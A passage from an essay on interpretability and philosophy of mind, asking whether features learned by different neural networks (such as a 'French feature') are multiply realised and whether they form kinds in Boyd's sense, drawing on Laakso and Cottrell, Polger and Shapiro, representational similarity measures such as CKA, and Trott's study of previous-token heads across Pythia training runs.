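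- The "sequential" encoding gave only the three digits of the sample's place in the list, where the samples were in order of colour.

Laakso and Cottrell compared the encodings to the sense organs of different species. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different weights. In a second experiment, they used all 61 original wavelength measurements for the real encoding and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

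| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights, 3 hidden units | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and gaussian encodings with one another, 3 hidden units | above 0.8 on average |
| Any of these three with the sequential encoding, 3 hidden units | somewhat lower |
| 3 to 10 hidden units, real encoding | 0.934 on average |
| 3 to 10 hidden units, sequential encoding | 0.934 on average |
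| Real with sequential encoding, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The agreement between the first three encodings is less surprising because the distances between samples were already almost the same in the real and gaussian encodings, and correlated at about 0.6 with those in the binary encoding. But the networks didn't simply copy their inputs. In the second experiment, the correlation between a network's hidden distances and its input distances averaged only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one.

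The sequential encoding is the hardest test, because it was almost uncorrelated with the others and contained no information about wavelengths. It also produced the worst result, a correlation of about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this low correlation was most likely due to shorter training in the second experiment, but they didn't report a longer run to confirm this.

The shared colour labels could explain much of the agreement. Suppose two networks with three hidden units push every unit to 0 or 1, so that each colour occupies its own corner of a cube. If each network assigned colours to corners at random, they would agree only by chance about whether red is closer to purple or to green. Yet with equal numbers of samples of each colour, the correlation between their distances would average about 0.83, because two samples of the same colour are at distance zero in both networks, while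 two samples of different colours never are. With ten hidden units, the average would be about 0.88. Real hidden units needn't go to such extremes, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a correlation of 0.8 may mostly reflect that both networks learned to separate the five colours, as Laakso and Cottrell trained them to do. The averages of 0.934 leave room for only a little further agreement.

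Even so, the experiments answer part of the 1992 objection by showing that researchers can compare two networks' activations without first matching their units, even if the networks have different numbers of units. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a similar approach for relating brain activity to computational models. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to test Churchland's account of representation and several rival accounts.

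### Same geometry, different content

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's results "a decisive answer" to the objection. Fodor and Lepore think he confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property that someone takes things to have. Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. If you think of Nebraska as a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara, your semantic space has a dimension that mine lacks. A method for comparing brains with different numbers of neurons can't measure how much that difference matters.

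Fodor and Lepore argue that even if contents depend on brain states, as physicalists hold, it doesn't follow that similar brain states have similar contents. A physicalist may conclude that two brain states have the same content if they are of exactly the same physical kind. But states that correspond under some mapping between brains of different sizes may be of different physical kinds, so we need a separate argument that the mapping preserves content.

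Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when all the French texts in a test set are parliamentary debates and none of the other texts are. A network that represents French and one that represents parliamentary language could then place the texts at the same relative distances, which would give a correlation of 1. Laakso and Cottrell's method uses the inputs to decide which activations to compare, so it can't distinguish properties that always occur together in those inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that similar comparisons can also mislead researchers about mechanisms.

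Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content could replace sameness of content in psychological explanations. Things are always similar in some particular respect, and which respect it is can determine what someone does. A fake diamond is similar to a real one, but a person who wants diamonds may not want the fake. In the same way, a direction that represents Romance languages is similar to one that represents French, but activating the Romance direction might promote Spanish words.

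Nor does a high correlation divide networks into kinds. If the distances in network X correlate at 0.8 with those in network Y, and those in Y correlate at 0.8 with those in network Z, the correlation between X and Z can be as low as

$$0.8 \times 0.8 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.8^2)(1 - 0.8^2)} = 0.28$$

If we used 0.8 as the threshold for having the same representation, network X could share one with Y, and Y with Z, without X sharing one with Z. A generalisation that holds in networks similar to X might then fail in networks that are similar to those but not to X.

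Fodor and Lepore accept that it is interesting to ask how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They compare it to asking how tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, which is a question about multiple realisation. But they don't think Churchland has answered this question either, because the effects of a brain state depend partly on the neurons around it. Suppose a pattern of activity in a small brain makes an animal flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and keep the connections between them, the same pattern may no longer cause flight.

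If we swapped the weights leading to the "red" and "blue" output units in one of the colour networks, it would call red samples blue and blue samples red, but its hidden activations and the distances between them would stay the same. A researcher who found that two language models arrange French and English texts in the same way would therefore still have to alter the activations in each model to find out whether they make it more likely to produce French words.

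## When do two networks realise a feature in different ways?

Kim's objection applies only to realisers that differ in kind, so it matters how we count them. Ramsey and colleagues' Network A has 384 versions with different weights and identical answers. If each version were a separate realisation of "Dogs have fur", multiple realisation would be everywhere, and we couldn't infer from it whether a generalisation carries over. Philosophers of mind have tried to say which differences count, and interpretability researchers need an answer too, because any method for comparing two networks detects some differences and ignores others.

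### Steel corkscrews and digital watches

Lawrence Shapiro proposed in 2000 that two realisers count as different only if they differ in properties that are causally relevant to the function (as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't realise "corkscrew" in different ways, because the properties they use to pull out corks are the same. Shapiro thinks that realisers that do differ in this way will have few interesting laws in common, and that the laws covering all of them will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that every mousetrap can catch mice.

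Thomas Polger and Shapiro later developed the test into four conditions, which they summarise in *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA. Things of types A and B are multiple realisers of a kind if:

1. One science or model classifies As and Bs as the same kind.
2. Another classifies them as different kinds.
3. The factors that lead the second to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them.
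4. The relevant variation between As and Bs is distinct from the variation that the first science already recognises within the kind.

Digital and analogue watches meet all four conditions. They keep time by different mechanisms, and keeping time is what makes them watches. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length are only variants of one realisation. An hourglass isn't enough like a watch to belong to the kind.

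An experiment on ferrets illustrates the fourth condition. Experimenters redirected the nerve fibres from the ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could still see, but they were worse than normal ferrets at telling visual stimuli apart. Janet Levin, in a review of Polger and Shapiro's *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), reports their further point that the rewired ferrets' sight was closer to normal the more their auditory cortex had reorganised to resemble visual cortex. The difference in tissue therefore explains why the rewired ferrets saw less well, and gives no evidence of a second way to see equally well. The same would be true of two networks if one had a noisier version of the other's French direction and promoted French words less reliably.

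The conditions are not easy to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes are a case of multiple realisation, but accepted in 2016 that they are. Mark Couch also finds two accounts of relevance in their book. The first is that the scientists who study the realisers determine which differences matter. The second is that a difference matters if it helps to explain how the thing performs its function.

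Interpretability researchers can't rely on the first account, because they have no settled classification of mechanisms. Williams and colleagues even doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which fits the second account.

### Matching the grain

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that multiple realisation seems so common because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Philosophers say that humans and octopuses both feel hunger, for example, and then point to the obvious differences between their brains. But humans and octopuses also seek different foods in different ways, so a finer description of hunger would separate them too. A coarser description of brains would group more of them together. In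 the early twentieth century, for instance, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann used a single numbering system for areas of the cortex in 55 species of mammal. Bechtel and Mundale argue that apparent cases of multiple realisation become much rarer if we describe mental states and brain states in equal detail. They add that it makes little sense to ask whether two states are the same without saying in what respect.

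It is easy to mismatch grains when comparing networks, for example by pairing a very coarse description of function, such as "has a French feature", with the finest possible description of its realisation, a table of weights. By that comparison, practically any two training runs realise French differently. When both descriptions are fine-grained, the French units in the two Pythia models differ in function as well as in weights, since silencing them raised the loss on French by very different amounts.

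It is less clear what "the same grain" means for two sciences with different vocabularies. *What is “the grain problem”?*, a post on the Brains Blog, orders vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision from coarse to fine, but has trouble finding a matching series for the brain. For networks, we can at least make the grain of the lower level exact by listing the changes to a layer we will disregard, such as renumbering its units or rotating its coordinates. The description becomes coarser as we disregard more changes.

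We also have to decide how much the function includes. Cao (2022), in *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism*, argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that complex, integrated functions impose tighter limits than the simple ones philosophers often use as examples. In the brain, processing information is inseparable from metabolism, and speed matters. Anything that reproduced only neurons' all-or-nothing electrical signals would leave out much of what the brain does. Cao is more optimistic about realising very specific capacities in other ways under restricted conditions, and counts some neural networks as fairly successful examples.

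Many internal states could perform the narrow function of promoting French words, but fewer could perform the richer function of doing so without disturbing the features for Spanish and Italian in a crowded layer. Two networks may therefore realise the narrow function differently even if the richer one has only one feasible realiser. *What the Func?* (Guest, Blokpoel and Van Rooij, 2026) starts from the ambiguity of "function", formalises its possible meanings in cognitive science, and then uses these to define multiple realisability.

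### Different parts with the same joint effect

According to Aizawa and Gillett's *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Kim and Shapiro rely on a mistaken "flat" view of realisation. On that view, a property and its realiser belong to the same individual, and the realiser has all the causal powers of the property it realises. It then seems to follow that realisers with different powers can't realise exactly the same property.

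Aizawa and Gillett defend a "dimensioned" view, on which the properties of a thing's parts can realise a property of the whole. For example, a potassium channel in a nerve cell lets potassium ions through quickly and blocks others. The channel is made of protein molecules that move relative to one another when the electrical charge changes. No single protein has the channel's power, but together they produce it. Parts with other powers might together produce exactly the same result.

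Aizawa has also described "compensatory differences", in which a change in one realising property makes up for a change in another. A single ReLU unit can illustrate this. Suppose its incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3. For any input $x$, its contribution to the next layer is

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) = 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(6x)$$

so weights of 6 and 1 would have the same effect.

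On the dimensioned view, we could say that these units realise one property in two ways. A defender of Shapiro's test could reply that only the product of the two weights is relevant to the contribution, and that product is 6 in both cases. Levin sides with Polger and Shapiro because she thinks Aizawa and Gillett's account makes multiple realisation too easy. Whichever label we choose, the equation shows that what we learn about one unit's contribution also holds for the other. Different parts therefore don't always make induction unsafe, and the laws they share needn't be uninteresting.

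Aizawa and Gillett's evidence comes from biology. For example, the arrangement of cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at different angles varies from one macaque to the next. Aizawa and Gillett admit that neuroscientists can't yet connect such variation to differences in what the neurons do, or connect those differences to a particular cognitive property. Researchers can investigate such connections directly in an artificial network by changing its weights and measuring the effects.

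### Four differences between networks

The order of the units is the shallowest difference. A hidden layer of $n$ units has $n!$ equivalent orderings, which for 1,000 units is about $4 \times 10^{2567}$. If a matrix $P$ reorders the units, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear step for each unit, then

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b) = (W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x + Pb)$$

Two networks that differ only in the order of their units do not realise a feature in different ways. A unit's number has no influence on what it does, so no useful classification of mechanisms would separate the two networks.

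Rotating the coordinates is sometimes as superficial a change as reordering them. In a transformer's residual stream, we can rotate the activation vectors and adjust all the weights that read from the stream or write to it so that every output stays the same. Transformers usually rescale the vector by its length before a layer reads it, but rotation doesn't change the length.

In a layer with a ReLU on each unit, rotating the activations before the ReLU and rotating them back afterwards generally changes what the layer computes. For example, the ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45°, we get $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

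One trained network might represent French by a single unit and another by a direction across many units. If later layers read both with a dot product, the two networks work in the same way, and the difference doesn't matter for detecting French. It would matter if we also required the feature to survive the loss of any one unit.

A different code goes deeper. Suppose two networks represent the four seasons. The first has one unit for each season, while the second uses two units as binary digits:

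| Season | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Spring | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Summer | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Autumn | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the first network, a single unit in the next layer with weights (1, 0, 0, 1) responds to winter and autumn but not to spring or summer. No unit in the second network can do this in one step, because its readings for winter and autumn always add up to the same total as its readings for spring and summer. A network without hidden units couldn't store Ramsey and colleagues' sixteen sentences for the same reason.

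Both networks use their codes to distinguish the seasons. The codes differ in what later layers can easily do with them, which is more than a difference in accuracy, so this case meets Polger and Shapiro's conditions for multiple realisation. The difference also matters for induction, because the generalisation that a single later unit can pick out any pair of seasons holds for the first network but not the second.

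The clearest case is when two networks compute a feature with different algorithms. To decide whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones, one network might count the ones and check the total. Another might keep a single digit and flip it each time it reads a one. Like the two watches, they produce the same result by different mechanisms. Only the counting network would fail on strings with more ones than it can count. Researchers have found such a pair, the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms, in networks trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours.

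### What measures of similarity ignore

Researchers often compare networks before they know what code or algorithm either one uses. They give both networks the same $m$ inputs and calculate how similar the activations are. Let $X$ contain the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ contain the second network's. Researchers first subtract the mean from each column. They can then use any of several measures:

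- One-to-one matching pairs each unit in one network with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs whose activations correlate most strongly.
- Orthogonal alignment rotates or reflects one set of activations to bring it as close as possible to the other, after giving both the same overall size.
- A general linear map predicts one set from the other using any matrix. The score is the share of the variance that it explains.
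- Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, gives a score without fitting a map:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Like Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of distances, CKA works even when the networks have different numbers of units.

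A small case shows how two measures can disagree. Suppose the first network has two units, and its activations for four inputs are $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The second network's activations are the same points rotated by 45°:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \\ -0.71 & -0.71 \\ -0.71 & 0.71 \\ 0.71 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

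Every unit in $X$ has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit in $Y$, so no pairing gives a good match. But $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ both have 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each has a norm of $\sqrt{8}$. The squared entries of $Y^{\top}X$ add up to 8. CKA is therefore $8 / (\sqrt{8} \times \sqrt{8}) = 1$.

The disagreement grows with the number of units. If the first network has 1,024 uncorrelated units with equal variance, a rotation can spread each of them evenly over all 1,024 units of the second. Every correlation between a unit in one network and a unit in the other then has magnitude $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 0.03, while CKA is still 1.

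The next table compares the measures on this case and four others. The sizes of the correlations count for unit matching, regardless of sign.

| Difference between the networks | Unit matching | Orthogonal alignment | Linear CKA | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in another order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations rotated by 45° | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of the two units ten times as active | 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1 |
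| Four-unit and two-unit codes for the seasons | 0.58 for the paired units | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 from four units to two, 0.67 from two to four |
| Same activations, different weights after this layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of measure partly determines what counts as a different realisation. With unit matching, a rotation counts as a difference even where it doesn't affect the outputs. With a general linear map, stretching one unit's activation doesn't count as a difference. That is reasonable if later weights compensate for the stretching, but if every unit carries random noise of a fixed size, stretching makes the feature easier to read.

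CKA gives the two codes for the seasons a similarity score of 0.82, although the next layer can do different things with each. The linear map reveals an asymmetry between the codes only if a researcher fits it in both directions. None of the measures can detect a difference in algorithm that lies outside the layers they compare.

The more transformations a measure ignores, the more easily two networks count as the same, and the less that result tells us. For a layer of 1,000 units, a rotation has 499,500 adjustable numbers, and a general linear map has a million. If there are only 1,000 inputs, a linear map can almost always reproduce one network's activations exactly from the other's, even if both are random. Testing the map on new inputs would show that the match doesn't generalise. CKA has no adjustable numbers, but it can also be high for unrelated activations when there are too few inputs.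 For two unrelated sets of random activations, each with $p$ units and $m$ inputs, it is about $p/(m + p)$. That is 0.5 for 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, and 0.05 for 1,000 units and 20,000 inputs. If we ignored every reversible transformation, any two networks that gave each input its own activation vector would count as the same.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, examined the limits of such comparisons in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. These networks compute $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $G$,

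$$W_2W_1 = (W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)$$

so a network can transform its hidden activations by $G$ without changing any output. Braun and colleagues found that networks can have similar representations without similar functions, and similar functions without similar representations. Requiring the networks to be robust to noise in their inputs didn't remove this freedom. Requiring them to be robust to noise in their weights did limit it, and forced them to use representations specific to the task. This is what we should expect if Cao is right that richer functions have fewer possible realisers.

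The best measure also depends on which generalisation a researcher wants to carry over. Suppose two features lie along the perpendicular directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ in one network. In another network, the second unit is ten times as active, so the directions are $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.98, which makes them look almost exactly opposed. But a later unit with weights $(1, 0.1)$ responds to the first feature and not at all to the second, so the features needn't interfere. A rule that predicts interference from the angle between two directions could therefore be right about the first network and wrong about the second, even though a general linear map matches the two networks perfectly. The French law covers only a reading and its effect, so it could still hold after the same stretching, as long as researchers look for the reading direction separately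 in each network.

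## Can features be kinds in Boyd's sense?

Richard Boyd argued that, in much of science, the members of a kind need not all share a defining property, though many philosophers have thought they must. If features are kinds of this sort, two networks could represent French in different layers or with different codes, and findings about one could still be a guide to the other, as long as the same causes shaped both.

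### Clusters of properties and their causes

In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), Boyd argues that causes can hold a loose cluster of properties together. He was replying to Ian Hacking, who thought that people, not nature, decide what belongs to a kind with no strict definition. Boyd defines a homeostatic property cluster kind by the properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so. He uses "mechanism" broadly to mean anything that causes the properties to recur together, as Ereshefsky and Reydon explain in *Scientific kinds* (2015).

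Boyd's main example is biological species. Members of a species resemble one another in anatomy, physiology and behaviour, but imperfectly. Cats typically have tails, but Manx cats don't. In species that reproduce sexually, interbreeding spreads genes through the population and keeps its members alike. *Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2015) quotes a 1999 paper in which Boyd adds other mechanisms, such as shared selection pressures and limits on how organisms can develop. *When Traditional Essentialism Fails* (Wilson, Barker and Brigandt, 2007) quotes the same paper on the view Boyd rejects, which defines a kind by "necessary and sufficient, intrinsic, unchanging, ahistorical properties". Boyd allows the cluster of shared properties to change over time, as it does when species evolve.

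Scientists have to find out which properties and mechanisms count towards membership, and how much. Sometimes nothing settles whether an individual belongs. New species evolve through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one. Boyd thinks a rule assigning every such population to one species or the other would hide the variation that evolution depends on. The latent in Gemma that ranked among the top two for both French and Spanish may be a similar case. If so, a researcher who labelled it only French or only Spanish would lose information about how far the network separates the two languages.

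According to Boyd's accommodation thesis, the categories we use for induction and explanation have to fit the causal structure of the world. Convention can settle what counts as a fish fork, because little depends on it, but not what counts as a gene. Boyd finds the underlying problem in John Locke. If samples of a substance have some power because of their microstructure, we can expect other samples to have it only if we have reason to think their microstructure is similar. Kim sets much the same requirement in his argument about jade. Boyd adds that we can't meet this requirement by logic alone, because we always rely on what we already know about causes to judge which predicates are projectible.

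A simple model shows how a common cause helps us infer some properties from others. Suppose that a direction in a network can have any of five properties, and that each property occurs in half of all directions. If the properties are independent, a direction with three of them has a 0.25 probability of having the other two. Now suppose that half the directions come from a common cause that produces each property with probability 0.9, while the rest have each property with probability 0.1. Each property still occurs in half of all directions. But after finding three of them in a direction, we can be more than 99% sure that it came from the common cause, and the probability that it has the other two rises to 0.81. The cluster is also imperfect in the way Boyd describes, because a direction with three of the properties and without the other two still has a 90% chance of coming from the common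 cause.

### A cluster for the French feature

Ereshefsky and Reydon report that Boyd distinguishes two ways of defining a kind. A programmatic definition gives the role that the kind plays in our theories. An explanatory definition gives the shared properties and causes that make it suitable for that role. "The internal state by which a network represents and uses the fact that a text is French" is a programmatic definition. For an explanatory one, we could start with these candidate properties:

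- the inputs that activate the feature, such as French prose and perhaps French names in English
- its effects on output, such as making French words more probable
- its relations to other features, such as its overlap with a Spanish feature
- its depth in the network
- the time at which it emerges during training

The definition of a feature already requires some suitable inputs and some use by the network. It leaves open depth, timing and relations to other features, so these are especially informative.

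Several parts of the training process could hold these properties together. If they do, changing each one should affect the cluster differently.

| Candidate mechanism | What it might explain | What should happen if researchers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | why a state that is active on French text also promotes French words | a network trained only to translate French into English should still respond to French text, but needn't promote French words |
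| Data statistics | when the feature emerges and how it relates to other features | with less French in the data, it should emerge later; with more documents that mix French and Spanish, the two directions should be less opposed |
| Architecture | the feature's depth, and whether it lines up with a unit | a network with fewer layers should form it in an earlier layer; a nonlinear step on each unit should make it more likely to line up with one |
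| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) | how quickly the feature emerges | smaller adjustments should delay it without much changing what activates it |
| Limited capacity | why the network uses one shared state, and why that state overlaps with others | more dimensions should reduce interference, and might allow many narrow associations to replace the shared state |

Some of these predictions may be wrong. If the objective and the data affected the French feature as the table suggests, we would know which of its properties to expect in a network trained with the same objective on different data. If its properties all varied independently, they would not form a cluster, and "French feature" would only be a convenient label.

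### Boyd and Fodor on why laws succeed

Fodor's account explains how a law about French could be true of many networks, but not why the separate physical laws beneath it should agree. On Boyd's account, they agree because similar training produced both the internal states and their effects. This is compatible with multiple realisation, since the same training process could produce different states in different networks.

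At the end of *Special Sciences*, Fodor observes that any two things, however different physically, have indefinitely many properties in common, and asks why the laws of the special sciences shouldn't hold among those properties. Millikan takes him to be resting laws on accidental convergence, which she thinks leaves too much to chance. She also asks what makes a law more than an accident if some realisers of its antecedent don't lead to its consequent.

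Boyd's account also avoids the circularity in Fodor's, which identifies kinds by their laws and laws by their kinds. Researchers can describe an objective, a data set and an optimiser without mentioning the French law, then test whether the law holds for networks trained with them. But this gives us reason to project the law only to networks in which the relevant mechanisms operated, so we would need new evidence for a new training method.

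The two accounts can also explain different things about the same exception. In the pentagon network, Fodor would use the angles between directions to explain why features 1 and 3 together produced feature 2. Boyd's account points to the reason the directions overlap at all, which is that training had to fit five features into two dimensions.

### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

Trott has come closest to testing which properties of a learned mechanism recur together. He studied previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which mechanisms in different networks might match. He modelled these on the ways neuroscientists compare types of brain cell. The axes resemble the candidate cluster for French, although the function axis would cover both what activates a feature and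 what the feature does.

| Axis | Question about two networks | What Trott found for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the components do the same thing? | heads with the right attention pattern formed, but he didn't test their effect on predictions |
| Development | Do they emerge at the same point in training? | yes, at about 1,000 steps |
| Position | Are they in the same layer, or at the same relative depth? | only to a limited extent |
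| Relation | Do they interact with other components in the same way? | not tested |
| Configuration | Do they occupy the same region of weight space or activation space? | not tested |

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token, it divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. If $A_h(i, j)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$, its score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

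$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1. One that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones scores about 0.14 on a 20-token sentence.

Trott gave the networks sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training and recorded the highest score of any head in each network. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in these scores across all 36 runs. Scores rose sharply between about 512 and 2,000 steps. At 1,000 steps, the networks had seen roughly 2 billion tokens and completed 0.7% of their training. The curves for networks of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for networks of different sizes.

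The layer in which the heads formed was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across all model sizes, later layers attended less to previous tokens, and there was some evidence that this attention peaked in the middle layers. If we treat these heads as a candidate kind, the results support including time of emergence in the property cluster, but not an exact layer.

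The 95% figure overstates how exact the timing is. Scores are low before the rise and high after it, so any curve that rises at about the right time will explain most of the variation. The runs also used much the same training recipe, so a shared learning-rate schedule could account for some of the shared timing.

Size had a small but consistent effect: in larger models the heads emerged slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher peaks. This suggests that architecture or capacity influences the cluster, but we can't tell which, because larger Pythia models differ from smaller ones in several ways. The larger models also have more heads, which tends to raise the highest score by chance alone. Trott thinks previous-token heads form because the preceding token is so useful for predicting the next one. Training a network on text with the words in random order could test this, because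 the preceding token should then be no more useful than any other.

A previous-token head is a component of a network, not a feature, so Trott's result gives no direct evidence about when or where features emerge. His population is also narrow, since all the networks belong to one family and learned from the same text. Even if all nine seeds of one size form such a head, the method used earlier for 20 seeds gives a lower bound of only 0.72 on the share of seeds that do so. Trott deliberately chose an easy case. If researchers can't generalise about a simple component across reruns of the same training, they have little hope of generalising about anything more complex.

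Induction heads may be a better example of a cluster. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. In the studies Trott reviews, these heads match across networks in function, development and relative position, and also in their relations to other components, because an induction head works with a previous-token head. Millikan quotes an earlier paper in which Boyd allows for clusters of this sort, where some properties favour the presence of others.

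### Which mechanisms count as the same?

If shared mechanisms unite a kind, we need to know when two mechanisms are the same. Carl Craver raised this problem in 2009. According to Slater, Craver argues that whether we group things together or separate them may depend on which mechanism we consider, and that human perspectives and conventions influence the choice. For example, a model that translates French into English and one that continues French text have different objectives but may learn from the same French sentences. We would separate them by objective but group them together by data.

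Craver also finds a regress in Boyd's account. On that account, your liver cells and mine belong to one kind because mechanisms of the same kind maintain them. We then have to say what makes those mechanisms the same kind. If we appeal to a further mechanism, the same question arises about it. If we say that they have the same kinds of parts and activities, we need an account of those kinds.

Part of this problem is easier for neural networks, because a researcher can copy the training code and data exactly, which gives a clear sense in which two runs have the same mechanisms. But that standard is too strict to be useful, because it would stop us projecting generalisations to a network trained on even slightly different data. To use a looser standard, we have to decide which differences to ignore.

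Experiments can guide that decision. If researchers swap one optimiser for another and the French law still holds, they can treat the two optimisers as the same mechanism for the purposes of that law, though perhaps not for a law about when the feature emerges. Human interests determine which law to study, but not the result of the swap. Researchers can therefore test and revise any particular classification, although this doesn't end Craver's regress, since each experiment takes some classification for granted.

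### Stability without a mechanism

Slater argues that mechanisms are neither sufficient nor necessary for the stability that makes a kind useful. The thermostat in his guest room is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but it keeps the temperature steady only if it stays switched on and the wiring doesn't fail. A robot built to switch it back on could also break down.

Properties can also stay together because nothing disturbs them. Slater describes two species of fruit fly that hardly differ but don't interbreed, so interbreeding can't be what keeps them alike. They may have inherited their features from a common ancestor and changed little since. Trained networks are a simpler example. If a network lost its French feature during training, it would make worse predictions on French text, and further training would probably build a replacement. After training, nothing would repair the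 loss, so the feature persists only because nobody changes the weights.

Slater therefore defines kinds by the stability itself, of which he distinguishes two forms. "Instance stability" means that a thing keeps the properties it has, as a released model does. "Cliquish stability" means that some properties of a cluster reliably indicate the rest. If Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim are a clique, seeing the first three at the mall is good evidence that Sarah and Tim are there too, however briefly they stay. Let $F$ be the whole cluster and $F_1, F_2, \dots$ various parts of it. Slater requires that

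$$p \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \big[(F_1x \Rightarrow Fx) \land (F_2x \Rightarrow Fx) \land \dots\big]$$

Here $\Rightarrow$ means "makes probable", and $p\mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow}$ means "if $p$ had been the case, it would still have been true that". The condition must hold for every supposition $p$ that is relevant to the field and compatible with these links and the laws of nature.

Induction across networks needs cliquish stability, meaning that the presence of some properties in a cluster reliably indicates the presence of the others. For example, a researcher who finds a direction that is active on French text wants to know whether it also promotes French words. In *LangFIR*, activity on every French sentence was a poor guide to whether a latent promoted French words until Wong and colleagues excluded the latents that also responded to random tokens.

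Slater's definition also explains why a category might be a kind for one purpose but not another. An engineer who steers a single released model needs the cluster to stay stable when the prompt changes. It doesn't matter to her whether the feature would have formed with another seed, but it does matter to someone who wants a theory of training.

We can accept Slater's definition and still look for mechanisms. He agrees that finding them can help us judge whether a cluster is stable. In the model with five properties, someone who knew only the probability of 0.81 could make the same predictions as someone who knew about the common cause. But only the second person would know to be careful with a network without that cause. Researchers who study a new model are usually in this situation.

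### Do functional kinds form clusters?

Ereshefsky and Reydon argue that Boyd's theory doesn't fit many of the kinds scientists use. Microbiologists, for instance, commonly place bacteria in the same species if their DNA is at least 70% similar by a standard laboratory test. They chose this threshold for practical reasons and make no claim about what keeps a species together.

Their objection about functional kinds applies most directly to features. Functions are multiply realisable, so a function may not pick out any one cluster of properties. They mention Elliott Sober's example of predators, which may share some functional properties, but too few to form the sort of cluster Boyd has in mind.

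The cluster for French doesn't include weights or coordinates, so the French feature can be a kind even if networks differ in those. But "French feature" could still turn out to be like "predator" if the states representing French in different networks all respond to French and promote French words, but have nothing else in common. The French law would then be a true but isolated regularity. The French feature is a kind in Boyd's sense only if further properties accompany its function often enough to support predictions.

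Ereshefsky and Reydon also object that some kinds have lasting differences within them, such as those between male and female mammals or between caterpillars and butterflies. Boyd suggested that the cluster could include conditional properties, such as "if male, then P". Critics reply that no biological mechanism underlies the claim that a particular female duck would have a green head if it were male. Conditionals about networks are easier to defend because researchers can test them. For example, they can test "if the layer applies a nonlinear step to each unit, the French feature tends to line up with a single unit" by training the same design with and without that step.

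Instead of Boyd's theory, Ereshefsky and Reydon propose judging the whole programme behind a classification. Its sorting rules should serve its aims, its principles should be empirically testable, and it should produce successful classifications better than its rivals do. A programme that sorted features using only sparse autoencoders would have trouble meeting the first requirement, because the autoencoder's loss doesn't measure what the network uses. Adding causal tests would bring the sorting rules closer to the programme's aim.

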